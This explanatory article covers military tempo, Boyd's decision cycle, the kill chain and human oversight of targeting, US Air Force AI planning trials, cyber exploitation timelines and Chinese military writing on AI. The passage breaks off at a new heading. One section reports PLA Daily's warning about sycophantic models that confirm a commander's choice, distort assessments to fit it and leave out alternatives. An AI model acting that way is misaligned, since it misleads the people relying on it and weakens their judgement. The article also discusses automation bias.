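# Operational tempo and human oversight against AI-enabled adversaries

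## What do tempo, initiative and human oversight mean in a military campaign?

Operational tempo is the speed and rhythm of a force's operations over time, relative to those of its enemy. Human oversight is the role people keep in deciding what their side attacks, when and why. Armed forces want to act at a pace the opponent cannot match, but they also want a person to judge each use of force and answer for it. These aims have always conflicted a little, but the enemy's people also had to observe, think and give orders. An AI-enabled adversary, which uses AI to speed up or automate parts of its decision-making, avoids some of that delay. Software can sort sensor data, propose targets and, in some weapons, open fire in less time than a staff officer needs to read a message.

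Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a retired fighter pilot and from US military doctrine, the written principles by which a force trains and plans.

### From a single strike to a war aim

Suppose an invader has taken a port and the province around it. The government that lost them wants to restore the old border without drawing the invader's nuclear-armed ally into the war. The government's forces plan to retake the port before winter. One night a drone collapses a road bridge that carries fuel to the invader's garrison.

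The U.S. Army doctrine publication *Operations* (ADP 3-0, 2019) would place these on three levels. Restoring the border belongs to the strategic level, where leaders combine diplomatic, informational, military and economic power to reach national objectives. The bridge strike is tactical, like any single battle, strike, movement or cyber operation. At the operational level, between these two, commanders plan and run the campaign, the series of related operations meant to bring the port back.

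The U.S. Army's field manual *FM 3-0* (2022) divides the top level in two, one for the national government and one for the commander responsible for a whole region. It also gives time scales for the bottom level. An engagement, usually between brigades or smaller units, lasts minutes or hours, while a battle between divisions and corps lasts days or months. Saving half an hour can therefore decide an engagement but make little difference to a battle.

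Operational art is the skill of connecting the levels of war. The U.S. Army describes it as pursuing strategic objectives through the "arrangement of tactical actions in time, space, and purpose". Timing matters because if the drone strikes the bridge after the garrison's tanks have crossed but before their fuel follows, the tanks are stranded, whereas a strike a day earlier would have warned them to stay on the far bank. Space matters because the fuel trucks can use a second crossing upstream unless it is also cut the same night. Purpose matters because the strike is meant to starve the garrison, so there is no reason to destroy the bridge if the garrison is already negotiating its surrender. The U.S. Army warns that without this context from the higher levels, tactical operations "devolve into a series of disconnected and unfocused actions".

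### Tempo and initiative

The U.S. Army's ADP 3-0 defines tempo as the "relative speed and rhythm of military operations over time", measured against the enemy. A force that advances twenty kilometres a day has a high tempo against an opponent who needs two days to move reserves, but a low one against an opponent who needs an hour. Operational initiative is "the setting of tempo and terms of action throughout an operation". The side that holds it forces the other to respond. A commander takes the initiative by confronting the enemy with several dilemmas at once, so that enemy commanders abandon the options they prefer, keep reacting and start to make mistakes. Signs of success include freedom to concentrate forces where the commander chooses, lighter resistance than expected, and a sudden rise in the rate of advance or fall in casualties.

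Army doctrine discourages delay. Commanders in an unclear situation tend to hesitate and gather more information, which may reduce the uncertainty but never removes it. Waiting for a perfect picture gives an adaptive enemy time to seize or regain the initiative. The doctrine advises commanders to learn by acting, which means sending reconnaissance forward, looking for openings and using them. Excessive caution can even lead to more deaths, because units that avoid risk miss brief opportunities. In the campaign for the port, a commander who holds back the strike for one more drone pass, to be sure that every tank has crossed, may wait so long that the fuel crosses too.

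The same chapter that recommends a higher tempo than the enemy's also holds that controlling tempo takes "both audacity and patience", so its advice is not simply to decide as fast as possible or to give the decision to whatever decides fastest. Commanders need audacity to start the actions that develop a situation, and patience to let it develop until the force can strike at the time and place that matter most. Moving fast also uses up fuel and ammunition and exhausts people, and a force that runs too hard reaches its culminating point, where it can no longer continue the attack. Commanders therefore vary the pace. They bypass fights they do not need, and they may accept a slower advance to deal with enemy units left behind the front, which could otherwise drag out the war. They also rely on mission command, which means stating the purpose and leaving subordinates to choose how to achieve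 it. The Army notes that swift campaigns have historically been the exception when the aim is to control terrain or a population.

*Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, separates speed from tempo more sharply. It assigns speed to the sensor and the shooter, and tempo to the operational and strategic levels, where the quality and timing of assessments count and "compressing the decision itself changes nothing". This goes too far, because the U.S. Army's own example of an officer who worries about tempo is a company commander, well within the tactical level, and a sound operational decision is still useless if it arrives after the tanks have refuelled. The distinction does help correct one common mistake, because a force can strike very quickly and still have a poor tempo if the order of its strikes produces no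 overall result.

The definitions above date from 2019, when ADP 3-0 was built around "unified land operations". The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-0 Operations* (2025), issued in March 2025, reflects a shift to multidomain operations, in which the Army combines its own capabilities with those of the other services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Army also reissued FM 3-0 that month, and Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, observes that multidomain operations have been the Army's organising principle since 2022. This makes timing harder for a planner, because the bridge strike may now depend on a satellite pass, a jamming aircraft and a cyber operation, all within the same few minutes.

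### The decision cycle

The usual account of what a faster side gains comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides published after his death, Boyd (2018) argued that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. This cycle is called the decision cycle, or OODA loop.

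The invader's commander in the port goes through Boyd's loop when the counterattack begins. Reports come in of landing craft to the north (observation). The commander interprets them in light of training, past experience and the staff's prior expectations (orientation), then orders the reserves north (decision). The reserves set off (action), and the results feed into the next round of observation. In the finished diagram of the loop, Boyd labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test. Orientation has the most inputs, including cultural traditions, previous experience and new information. The diagram also has a path of "implicit guidance and control", by which a trained person goes from orientation to action without making an explicit decision.

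Acting inside this cycle means changing the situation before the opponent's response takes effect. The reserves reach the northern beach, but the landing there was small and the main force is coming ashore in the south, so the order no longer fits the situation. The commander turns the reserves around, but the front has moved again by the time they arrive. According to Boyd, the damage is mental as well as physical. The opponent can no longer form an accurate picture of events, and so overreacts to some things and underreacts to others. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes a passage in which Boyd also lists mistrust, fear and panic as intended effects.

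A force can produce this mismatch by speeding itself up or by slowing its adversary down. Boyd wanted to do both, slowing the adversary by obscuring what it sees and impeding what it does. A decoy landing or a jammed radio net can put a slow force inside a quicker opponent's decision cycle.

Boyd preferred examples from air combat, and one on the slides is the American F-86 fighter against the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea. The essay *Non-Book Review* recounts that, on paper, the MiG could out-climb, out-accelerate and out-turn the F-86. The usual explanation for the F-86's success is that its pilot saw more through a bubble canopy and, with powered controls, could switch manoeuvres sooner.

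Many readers reduced all this to the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins", which INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, calls an over-simplification. Boyd seldom wrote about the loop on its own. According to *Influence strategies*, on the blog Slightly East of New, "OODA loop" nearly always followed the word "inside", and Boyd first defined it on paper in his last briefing, finished in January 1996. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, explains that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Whether the shorter cycle wins is a separate question, which has its own critics and formal models.

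U.S. Army doctrine has nonetheless adopted the idea. ADP 3-0 tells commanders to process information quickly to stay inside the enemy's decision-making cycle, and FM 3-0 gives a five-step version: sense, understand, decide, act and assess.

### The kill chain

A kill chain is the same kind of cycle applied to a single target. It runs from finding the target to striking it and checking the result, and American forces commonly divide it into six steps. An example target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher near the port.

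1. **Find.** A drone picks up a large vehicle under some trees.
2. **Fix.** A second sensor gives its exact position, and an analyst or a program identifies it as a launcher.
3. **Track.** The vehicle moves off, and the sensors have to keep it in view.
4. **Target.** The staff choose a weapon, look at what stands nearby, make sure that no friendly aircraft will be in the way, and ask for approval.
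5. **Engage.** The order goes out, a crew fires, and the missile needs time to arrive.
6. **Assess.** Someone looks again to see whether the launcher is destroyed. If it is not, the chain starts over.

People call it a chain because it fails if one link fails, and because errors in one step carry over into later ones. If the force mistakes a crane for a target in step two, it can carry out the other four steps perfectly and still kill the crane driver. Formal approval comes in step four, but much of the judgement that matters for the driver happens earlier, during identification.

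### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Armed forces and lawyers describe a person's place in such a chain in relation to the machine's loop of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system may find the launcher and aim at it, but it fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

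One practical test is what the system does if the person does nothing. It holds fire if the person is in the loop and shoots if the person is on the loop. Someone on the loop can end up effectively out of the loop without anyone changing a setting, because a supervisor who has two seconds to understand an engagement and veto it has little control over it.

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. A program that ranks twenty suspected launchers and drafts the strike orders is a decision-support system, even if it contains far more AI than an autonomous weapon such as a simple drone that homes in on any radar it detects. An officer who approves all twenty recommendations in twenty minutes, without opening the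 imagery, is overseeing the program in name only. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

### What the oversight is for

The simplest reason to keep a person involved is that systems make mistakes, and a person may have information the system lacks. For example, if software detects a column of trucks approaching the bridge, an officer who has heard that the town is evacuating would take them to be families leaving.

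The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, and to hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. To make that comparison, someone has to know how much attacking the bridge would help the campaign that night. ADP 3-0 requires commanders, staffs and subordinates to ensure that their decisions comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot.

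An accurate and lawful strike on a bridge can still be a blunder if the far end is in the territory of the enemy's nuclear-armed ally, which the government is trying to keep out of the war. The U.S. Army recognises that commanders fighting nuclear-armed enemies may have to limit how deep they strike and which objectives they pursue. A targeting program given only the bridge's military value cannot account for the risk of widening the war.

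Oversight also establishes who is responsible for a strike. When a strike goes wrong, investigators, courts and the public need to find a person who had the authority to decide and enough knowledge to decide well. If the person who approved it lacked that knowledge, their signature identifies them but does little else to establish responsibility.

### An hour against a minute

The counterattacking force is now ferrying troops across the river below the broken bridge. The invader has linked its drones to its rocket launchers and uses software to choose the targets, so a launcher can fire a minute after a drone spots a ferry. The launcher then drives to a new position and is ready to fire again ten minutes later.

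An opposing drone detects the launch. The staff confirm what the vehicle is, look for civilians in the farmhouse beside it, consult the legal adviser, clear the airspace and take the request to the commander. This takes an hour. By the time the commander approves the strike, the launcher has left the target location and has had time to fire about six more times from other places. The same delay would have made almost no difference to a strike on the bridge, because the bridge cannot move.

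The commander could let a machine return fire within a minute of every launch. That might save the ferries, but nobody would have looked at the farmhouse or checked which side of the border the launcher was on before the rockets landed.

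## How fast can an AI-enabled opponent act?

The example of a launcher firing a minute after a drone spots a ferry is invented. The best real timings come from the United States, where the Air Force has given people and software the same planning problems and published some of the results. The evidence on China is mainly what its officers write and what its armed forces ask companies to build. The American figures suggest what a well-equipped opponent could do, but they do not show how far any rival has progressed.

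### Choosing a weapon in eight seconds

The Air Force calls its tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DASH-2 was held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one military team watched crews of battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and had two weeks to build software to help them. The crews' task was to pick the best available weapon for an already identified target, which is part of the fourth step of the kill chain. The organisers then compared the crews' results with and without the software.

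Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the tests, gave reporters the timings. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The outlet's figure of 400 times faster compares the time per plan:

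- People took 960 seconds for three plans, or 320 seconds per plan.
- The software took 8 seconds for ten plans, or 0.8 seconds per plan.
- 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400.

A commander waiting for a set of options gets it in eight seconds instead of 960, which is a smaller gain of 120 times. The rest of the 400-fold gain comes from the software writing more plans, which only helps if someone can use them.

Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software assigning a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. A plan like that looks sound, and finding the mistake takes someone who knows the weapon and the forecast. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better, but still wanted a person to check that each plan was viable and to make the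 decision.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This could be true even if Claude is right, because staff working under time pressure also write plans that fail. But the department did not give the crews' error rate, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

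The department disclosed that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a batch of ten would contain seven usable plans, more than twice as many as the staff wrote in 16 minutes, and three bad ones that somebody would have to spot. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than any commander could read.

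In the first sprint, earlier the same year, AI sped up planning only sevenfold by the Air Force's count, with no more mistakes than people made. The 400-fold speedup therefore applies to one task and one set of tools, not to military staff work in general.

### Planning a whole operation

In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British crews had a harder task. They had to plan whole sequences of actions, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defences it would need. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. The article also describes the machines as "up to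 90% faster", which does not quite fit these times, since cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two.

The two percentages compare the best AI tool with the average crew, so readers can learn little from them about AI tools in general. A fair comparison would put the average tool beside the average crew, or the best tool beside the best crew. Henley doesn't give the weaker tools' scores or the strongest crew's score.

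Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the conditions also favoured the software. Most of the crews knew air operations, but the organisers also asked them to protect a disabled navy ship and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. For secrecy, the crews used unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. They read about 20 pages of background documents beforehand but forgot or misremembered parts of them under deliberate time pressure.

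The software had received the same documents and retained all the information in them. However, the company behind the 97% tool had first adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The figure of under a minute excludes that work because it was done before timing began. In a campaign, reports arrive late, contradict each other and come in the wrong format, and a person or a program has to sort them out before the tool can use them.

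Weather, which had caused the example error in DASH-2, played a limited part in DASH-3 because the simulation could not fully include it. The organisers instead introduced events such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% figure therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools would avoid sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

Some of the crews' handicaps would exist in war too. Real staffs are tired and often face problems they have never trained for, and an opponent with well-prepared software could gain most at those moments. The test is a poorer guide to how an experienced staff would perform on a familiar problem with its own data.

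Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce a plan that a force can carry out. Suppose every step took 19 minutes. The whole process would last a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7%. The gain grows only as software takes over the other steps, which the Air Force intends it to do. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

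A larger experiment in May 2026 combined three of these steps: recommending what to do about a target, matching weapons to it, and building the full plan around them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but finished five or six in the same time with the software. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but it describes people and software finishing a job together, which is closer to how a headquarters would work.

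The drop from 400 times to five or six is roughly to be expected once people read the plans. If an officer in DASH-2 had spent one minute checking each of the software's plans, each would have taken about 61 seconds, compared with 320 for a plan written by the staff. Checked plans would then have appeared only about five times faster than the staff's, even though the software still wrote plans 400 times faster.

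Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for a later sprint. In it, Ohlund said the experiments were moving on to ambiguous problems in which crews have to weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. A score such as "97% viable" will be harder to produce for such problems.

### Getting a warning to the cockpit

One of the largest gains US forces have reported from combat came from delivering information faster. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to a Senate committee in May 2026, during the US campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

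Drones and crewed aircraft were flying near Iranian threats that national intelligence agencies could see. The intelligence was Top Secret, but the crews could receive it only at the lower Secret level. People extracted the relevant facts, converted them to Secret and passed them on, and the information took 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit or a drone's control station. A small team then built AI "bots" that did this in two to three seconds, with humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

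Conley said the command's data indicated that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but the article does not give a number or explain how anyone estimated it. The reduction in delay is easier to believe, because the work mostly involved handling and forwarding information. A warning about a missile battery that arrives half an hour late may come after the aircraft has already flown over it, though a pilot who gets the warning in three seconds still has to decide whether to turn.

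| Work | People alone | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing weapons for targets (DASH-2) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 400 times per plan, 120 times per batch |
| Planning a whole operation (DASH-3) | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | At least 19 times |
| Finishing a task with people using the tools (May 2026) | 50–60 minutes | About 10 minutes | 5 or 6 times |
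| Passing a threat warning to an aircrew (Iran, 2026) | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds | 400 to 900 times |

Steps that software carries out without waiting for anyone are hundreds of times faster. In the one case that includes people finishing the job, the process is five or six times faster. An opponent's speed therefore depends a great deal on where its own people are involved in the process. A mistake in the automated warning system could leak a secret or send a pilot the wrong way. These are serious errors, but the system does not choose anyone to kill, so a force can accept less checking there than it would before a strike.

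### Cyber attack

Cyber attacks have come closest to running at machine speed, because nothing physical has to move and software can in principle handle every step from finding a weakness to exploiting it. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws with little or no human input.

The usual measure of pace in this field is the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation, meaning its use in an attack. After disclosure, defenders try to install a repair, called a patch, before attackers get in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploitation of 63 days in 2018. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, now estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that attackers, on average,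 started using a flaw a week before its patch came out. Approving patches faster does not help defenders during that week, because there is no patch to approve.

Mandiant also measured how long criminals who break into a network take to hand it over to a second group, which then steals or locks up the data. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Intruders increasingly install the second group's tools during the break-in, so the handover is fast because the people involved prepared it and made their decisions well beforehand.

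Other data from 2026 show a slower and less regular trend. The security company VulnCheck tracks every flaw it knows attackers have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of these flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. The share for 2024 was 23.6%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the drop reversed the previous year's rise.

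Mandiant's figure of minus seven days and VulnCheck's figure of 80 days can both be right because Mandiant reports the mean time from the patch's release, whereas VulnCheck reports the median time from the flaw's publication and includes flaws that attackers first used months or years later. Both figures fell, but neither means that attackers exploit every new flaw at once. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in its earlier counts, even though the number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that the number of serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, but it counts a narrower group than VulnCheck does.

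The Cipher Brief article relies on more dramatic figures from an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock. According to the tracker, the mean time from disclosure to the first observed exploit fell below a month in 2025 and below a week and then a day in 2026, and is projected to fall below a minute by 2028. VulnCheck's 80-day median shows how much these figures depend on which flaws one counts.

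AI accounts for only part of the speed of these attacks. Mandiant found attackers using language models during intrusions, but it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it attributed most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Much of the acceleration therefore came from better-organised attackers, and AI adds to a pace that defenders already struggled to match. The US cybersecurity agency now recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

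Attackers who break in quickly may still spend months inside a network. In Mandiant's investigations, espionage groups went undetected for a median of 122 days because they aimed to stay inside and collect information.

The Cipher Brief article also argues that AI can shrink observation and orientation almost to nothing, but that a person at the decision step keeps the whole cycle at human speed, so a rival willing to remove that person would be faster by orders of magnitude. It asserts that America's adversaries are already moving towards machine speed faster than the United States. Its evidence concerns software flaws and what AI tools can do, and does not show that any rival's armed forces have given up human approval of lethal strikes. China has the most public writing on the subject.

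### What Chinese officers write about speed and command

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* lists three overlapping phases of military modernisation in Chinese doctrine: mechanization (modern machines), informatization (networks and data) and intelligentization (AI). Chinese writers call fighting in the third phase "intelligentized" warfare. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, they expect it to speed up the entire decision cycle, and some expect it to increase the advantage of moving first.

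Some of these writers want machines to decide as well as advise. A major general who heads an engineering university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote in a leading Chinese defence journal that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported this in August in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. Another article in the same journal, by a group of military scholars, more modestly recommended algorithms that help commanders process information and develop plans. A Chinese text on air power, which The Washington Times (2026) describes, predicts that groups of uncrewed aircraft will fight under AI "decision-making and management systems", but like the two articles it is a statement of ambition.

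The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, regularly insists that a human commander must keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number that explicitly gave a person final authority over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for them, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose proportionally less, from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

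Lim cautions that a keyword search measures how often a newspaper uses a phrase, and that this newspaper prints nothing without official permission. The articles therefore show the position the institution has chosen to repeat, but not what officers privately think or how they would behave under attack.

The official position also allows very fast weapons. Articles in the newspaper discuss humans in, on and out of the loop, and accept that commanders may delegate limited autonomy as long as they can intervene. On this view, a Chinese commander could authorise a battery to return fire automatically within a set area and still have made the decision. Anyone planning against such a battery should expect return fire within seconds, even if they fully accept the official statements about human command.

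Some recent PLA Daily articles warn that fast advice may be poor advice. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes one from June about models that tell users what they want to hear. The article warns that such a model could confirm a choice a commander had already made, distort the assessment to fit it and leave out the alternatives. Planning would be quicker because nobody would stop to argue, but the plan might be wrong. A November article on AI-assisted command, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (PLA Daily, 2026), argued that AI lets commanders see more and calculate faster but doesn't remove uncertainty, which becomes less visible and enters every link of the chain of command.

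### What the Chinese military is buying and using

Procurement records are better evidence than essays because they show where an organisation is willing to spend money. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid for work) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

Many requests were for decision-support systems. One was for software to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" with little delay, so that units in different domains could share reconnaissance and supporting fire. Others were for programs that would scan news and social media to predict unrest and political tension, which would inform decisions at a much higher level than a single strike.

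Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, the first three steps of the kill chain. The PLA wanted software that could combine satellite images, radar and video, follow ships across the sea, and recognise submarines by their sound. A few requests were for assessing damage after a strike. This emphasis makes sense for a force that expects to fight American ships and submarines, because the time it takes to find them limits how soon it can attack. The emphasis also means that a human could still decide whether to fire while everything before that decision becomes faster.

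However, most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months away, which Probasco and colleagues read as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons, and their collection excludes classified documents. The collection therefore shows the breadth of the PLA's interest, but not which projects succeeded or whether any unit uses the results.

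Public evidence of actual use is thin. Liu notes that China's military has said it uses AI on multiple weapon platforms, including uncrewed ones, but the article gives no timings and does not explain what the AI does. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says the PLA has run successful experiments but finds a gap between what it has demonstrated and what it expects. It argues that Chinese writers often treat AI as a shortcut that will make up for a lack of combat experience, and that this may hide problems in training and campaign design. None of these works gives a Chinese figure comparable to the 16 minutes and eight seconds of DASH-2.

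### What could slow China down

A headquarters that receives a plan in eight seconds gains little if approval must pass through several levels of command. Some PLA researchers recommend mission command as the remedy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, explain that this is difficult for China because the Communist Party strongly prefers to keep the armed forces under central political control, and the dual structure of Party and military command already slows decisions. The RAND researchers expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly.

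An uneven reform could make the PLA harder to predict without making it faster overall. Some units might act quickly and well, while others exceeded their authority. Senior commanders could also bypass the officers between them and the front, and those officers might have little trust in their own subordinates. The PLA's adversary would then face fast action in some places and, in a crisis, the risk that a unit had acted without Beijing's approval.

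Bad data is a second obstacle, which Chinese authors discuss openly. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connect AI with training data and its quality, with the annual count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Their authors warn, for example, that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. They also describe systems with "high score, low ability", which do well in evaluations because the training examples were too narrow. The same worry might apply to the DASH-3 results, where a tool scored 97% on specially prepared data.

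Lim adds a political cause. In January 2026 the Chinese government announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have now gone. Lim argues that officers who watch their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. Their false reports then go into the software that is supposed to help commanders judge. The military's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warn against "fabricated training results", so the falsification is publicly acknowledged.

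The purges are also relevant to why China wants decision-support software. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees it as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for the idea that AI could replace experienced commanders. China's leaders may pursue that idea anyway, but they would be relying on machines for judgement that the military publicly says should come from people.

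False reporting would slow some systems more than others. A program that recommends when to start an invasion needs to know how many units can fight and for how long, so it depends on officers reporting honestly about things like spare parts, whereas a program that recognises ships in satellite images does not. The PLA could therefore become very fast at finding and tracking targets while its decisions about a campaign stayed slow or became worse. Its procurement requests are consistent with this, as they emphasise finding, fixing and tracking targets.

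### The war in Ukraine

RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* describes Delta, a decision-support system that Ukrainian forces used more and more widely from 2023 in the war with Russia. It combines information from many sources into one picture of the battlefield, and the article argues that forces without such a system would struggle to match its speed and precision. Delta mainly speeds up observation and part of orientation, and a person still has to decide whether to strike.

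The article gives no timings, and its largest claim for AI-enabled decision support is doubtful. It suggests that this software has partly offset Russia's advantage in numbers, and cites the fighting north of Kyiv, where Ukrainian forces defeated an offensive despite being outnumbered 12 to one. But that battle took place in early 2022, and the article itself dates Delta's wide use to a later year. The article also speculates that such software nudged both sides towards static, attritional warfare, because losses are easier to count than surprise, but it acknowledges that this cannot be proved.

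Both Russian and Ukrainian forces have also used attack drones with automatic terminal guidance. The operator still has to find a target on the video feed and select it, but software on the drone then steers it through the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Once the link is lost, the operator can no longer call the drone back if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

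## When does deciding faster than the opponent win?

Software that plans in seconds helps an opponent only if the time it saves changes the fighting. Many military writers assume that it will. The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine publication MCDP 6 says that the side that consistently completes the decision cycle faster gains "an ever-increasing advantage with each cycle", while the slower side falls further behind and becomes less able to cope.

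The idea that deciding faster wins suits air combat, where it originated. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Boyd and Manoeuvre Warfare* describes a later parallel to the F-86 over Korea. Test pilots preferred the YF-16 prototype to the YF-17, which was better on paper, and Boyd again attributed this to faster changes of manoeuvre. A pilot in a dogfight has few things to watch and an aircraft that responds almost at once, so deciding a second sooner means acting nearly a second sooner. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, notes that people have since applied the loop far beyond air combat, most recently in the debate about AI.

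American policy documents also praise speed, but of a different kind. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January calls the move to military AI a race. A passage quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* concludes that "speed wins", meaning the speed at which the armed forces learn and adopt new tools. A force could learn and adopt tools faster than its opponent and still gain little from deciding faster in battle.

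### Adding up the response time

A force's response time has three parts:

response time = detection + decision + physical action

Suppose two fleets each want to intercept an enemy convoy. Both need 30 minutes to detect and identify it and 240 minutes to sail within missile range. One fleet's software decides in two minutes, while the other's staff take an hour.

- Software: 30 + 2 + 240 = 272 minutes
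- Staff: 30 + 60 + 240 = 330 minutes

The software decides 30 times faster, but this shortens the response by only about 18%. Even an instant decision would save just two more minutes, because the ships still need time to sail.

The 58 minutes can matter if a deadline falls between the two fleets' response times. If the convoy reaches the protection of its own coastal missiles after 300 minutes, the faster fleet catches it and the slower one doesn't. If it takes 400 minutes, both fleets catch it, and if it takes 200, neither does. The time saved also adds up over repeated responses, as the Marine Corps expects. By the time the slower fleet has completed five responses, the faster one has completed six, if it still has the fuel and missiles for the sixth.

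Missile defence is different because everything except the decision takes seconds. Suppose a missile will hit a ship two minutes after it comes within radar range. The radar needs 10 seconds to track it, and an interceptor needs 50 seconds to launch and reach it, which leaves 60 seconds for the decision. If software decides in two seconds, the interceptor reaches the missile with 58 seconds to spare, which may be enough for a second shot if the first misses. An officer who decides in 40 seconds can also stop the missile, but has no time for a second shot. A staff that needs an hour cannot stop it.

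Defense One's *Military seeks to disrupt the enemy's decision cycle* (2010) quotes a common argument for accepting a quick decision that is only 80% right. In this argument, the slower side may decide better, but its decisions will always lag because the faster side is "making maneuvers faster than you're making decisions". That could be true of the missile but not of the fleets, because a manoeuvre that takes four hours gives the opponent time for several one-hour decisions.

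Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, also write the cycle time as a sum of delays. In their formula for the shortest possible cycle, the delay in exchanging information appears four times, once for each step of the loop, while the delays for deciding, deploying and engaging appear once each. Cutting a minute from every information exchange would therefore save four minutes, compared with one minute for the same cut to the decision.

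Lu and colleagues claim, as a law of future warfare, that units that judge and decide quickly will take the initiative. Their simulated tank battle cannot test this, because they set the decision times by hand and gave the side with fewer tanks the longer ones. With 500 tanks against 200, for example, the larger force gets a decision time of 0.3 and the smaller one 1.0. If the larger force wins, nobody can tell whether it won through speed or numbers.

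### Late decisions and bad decisions

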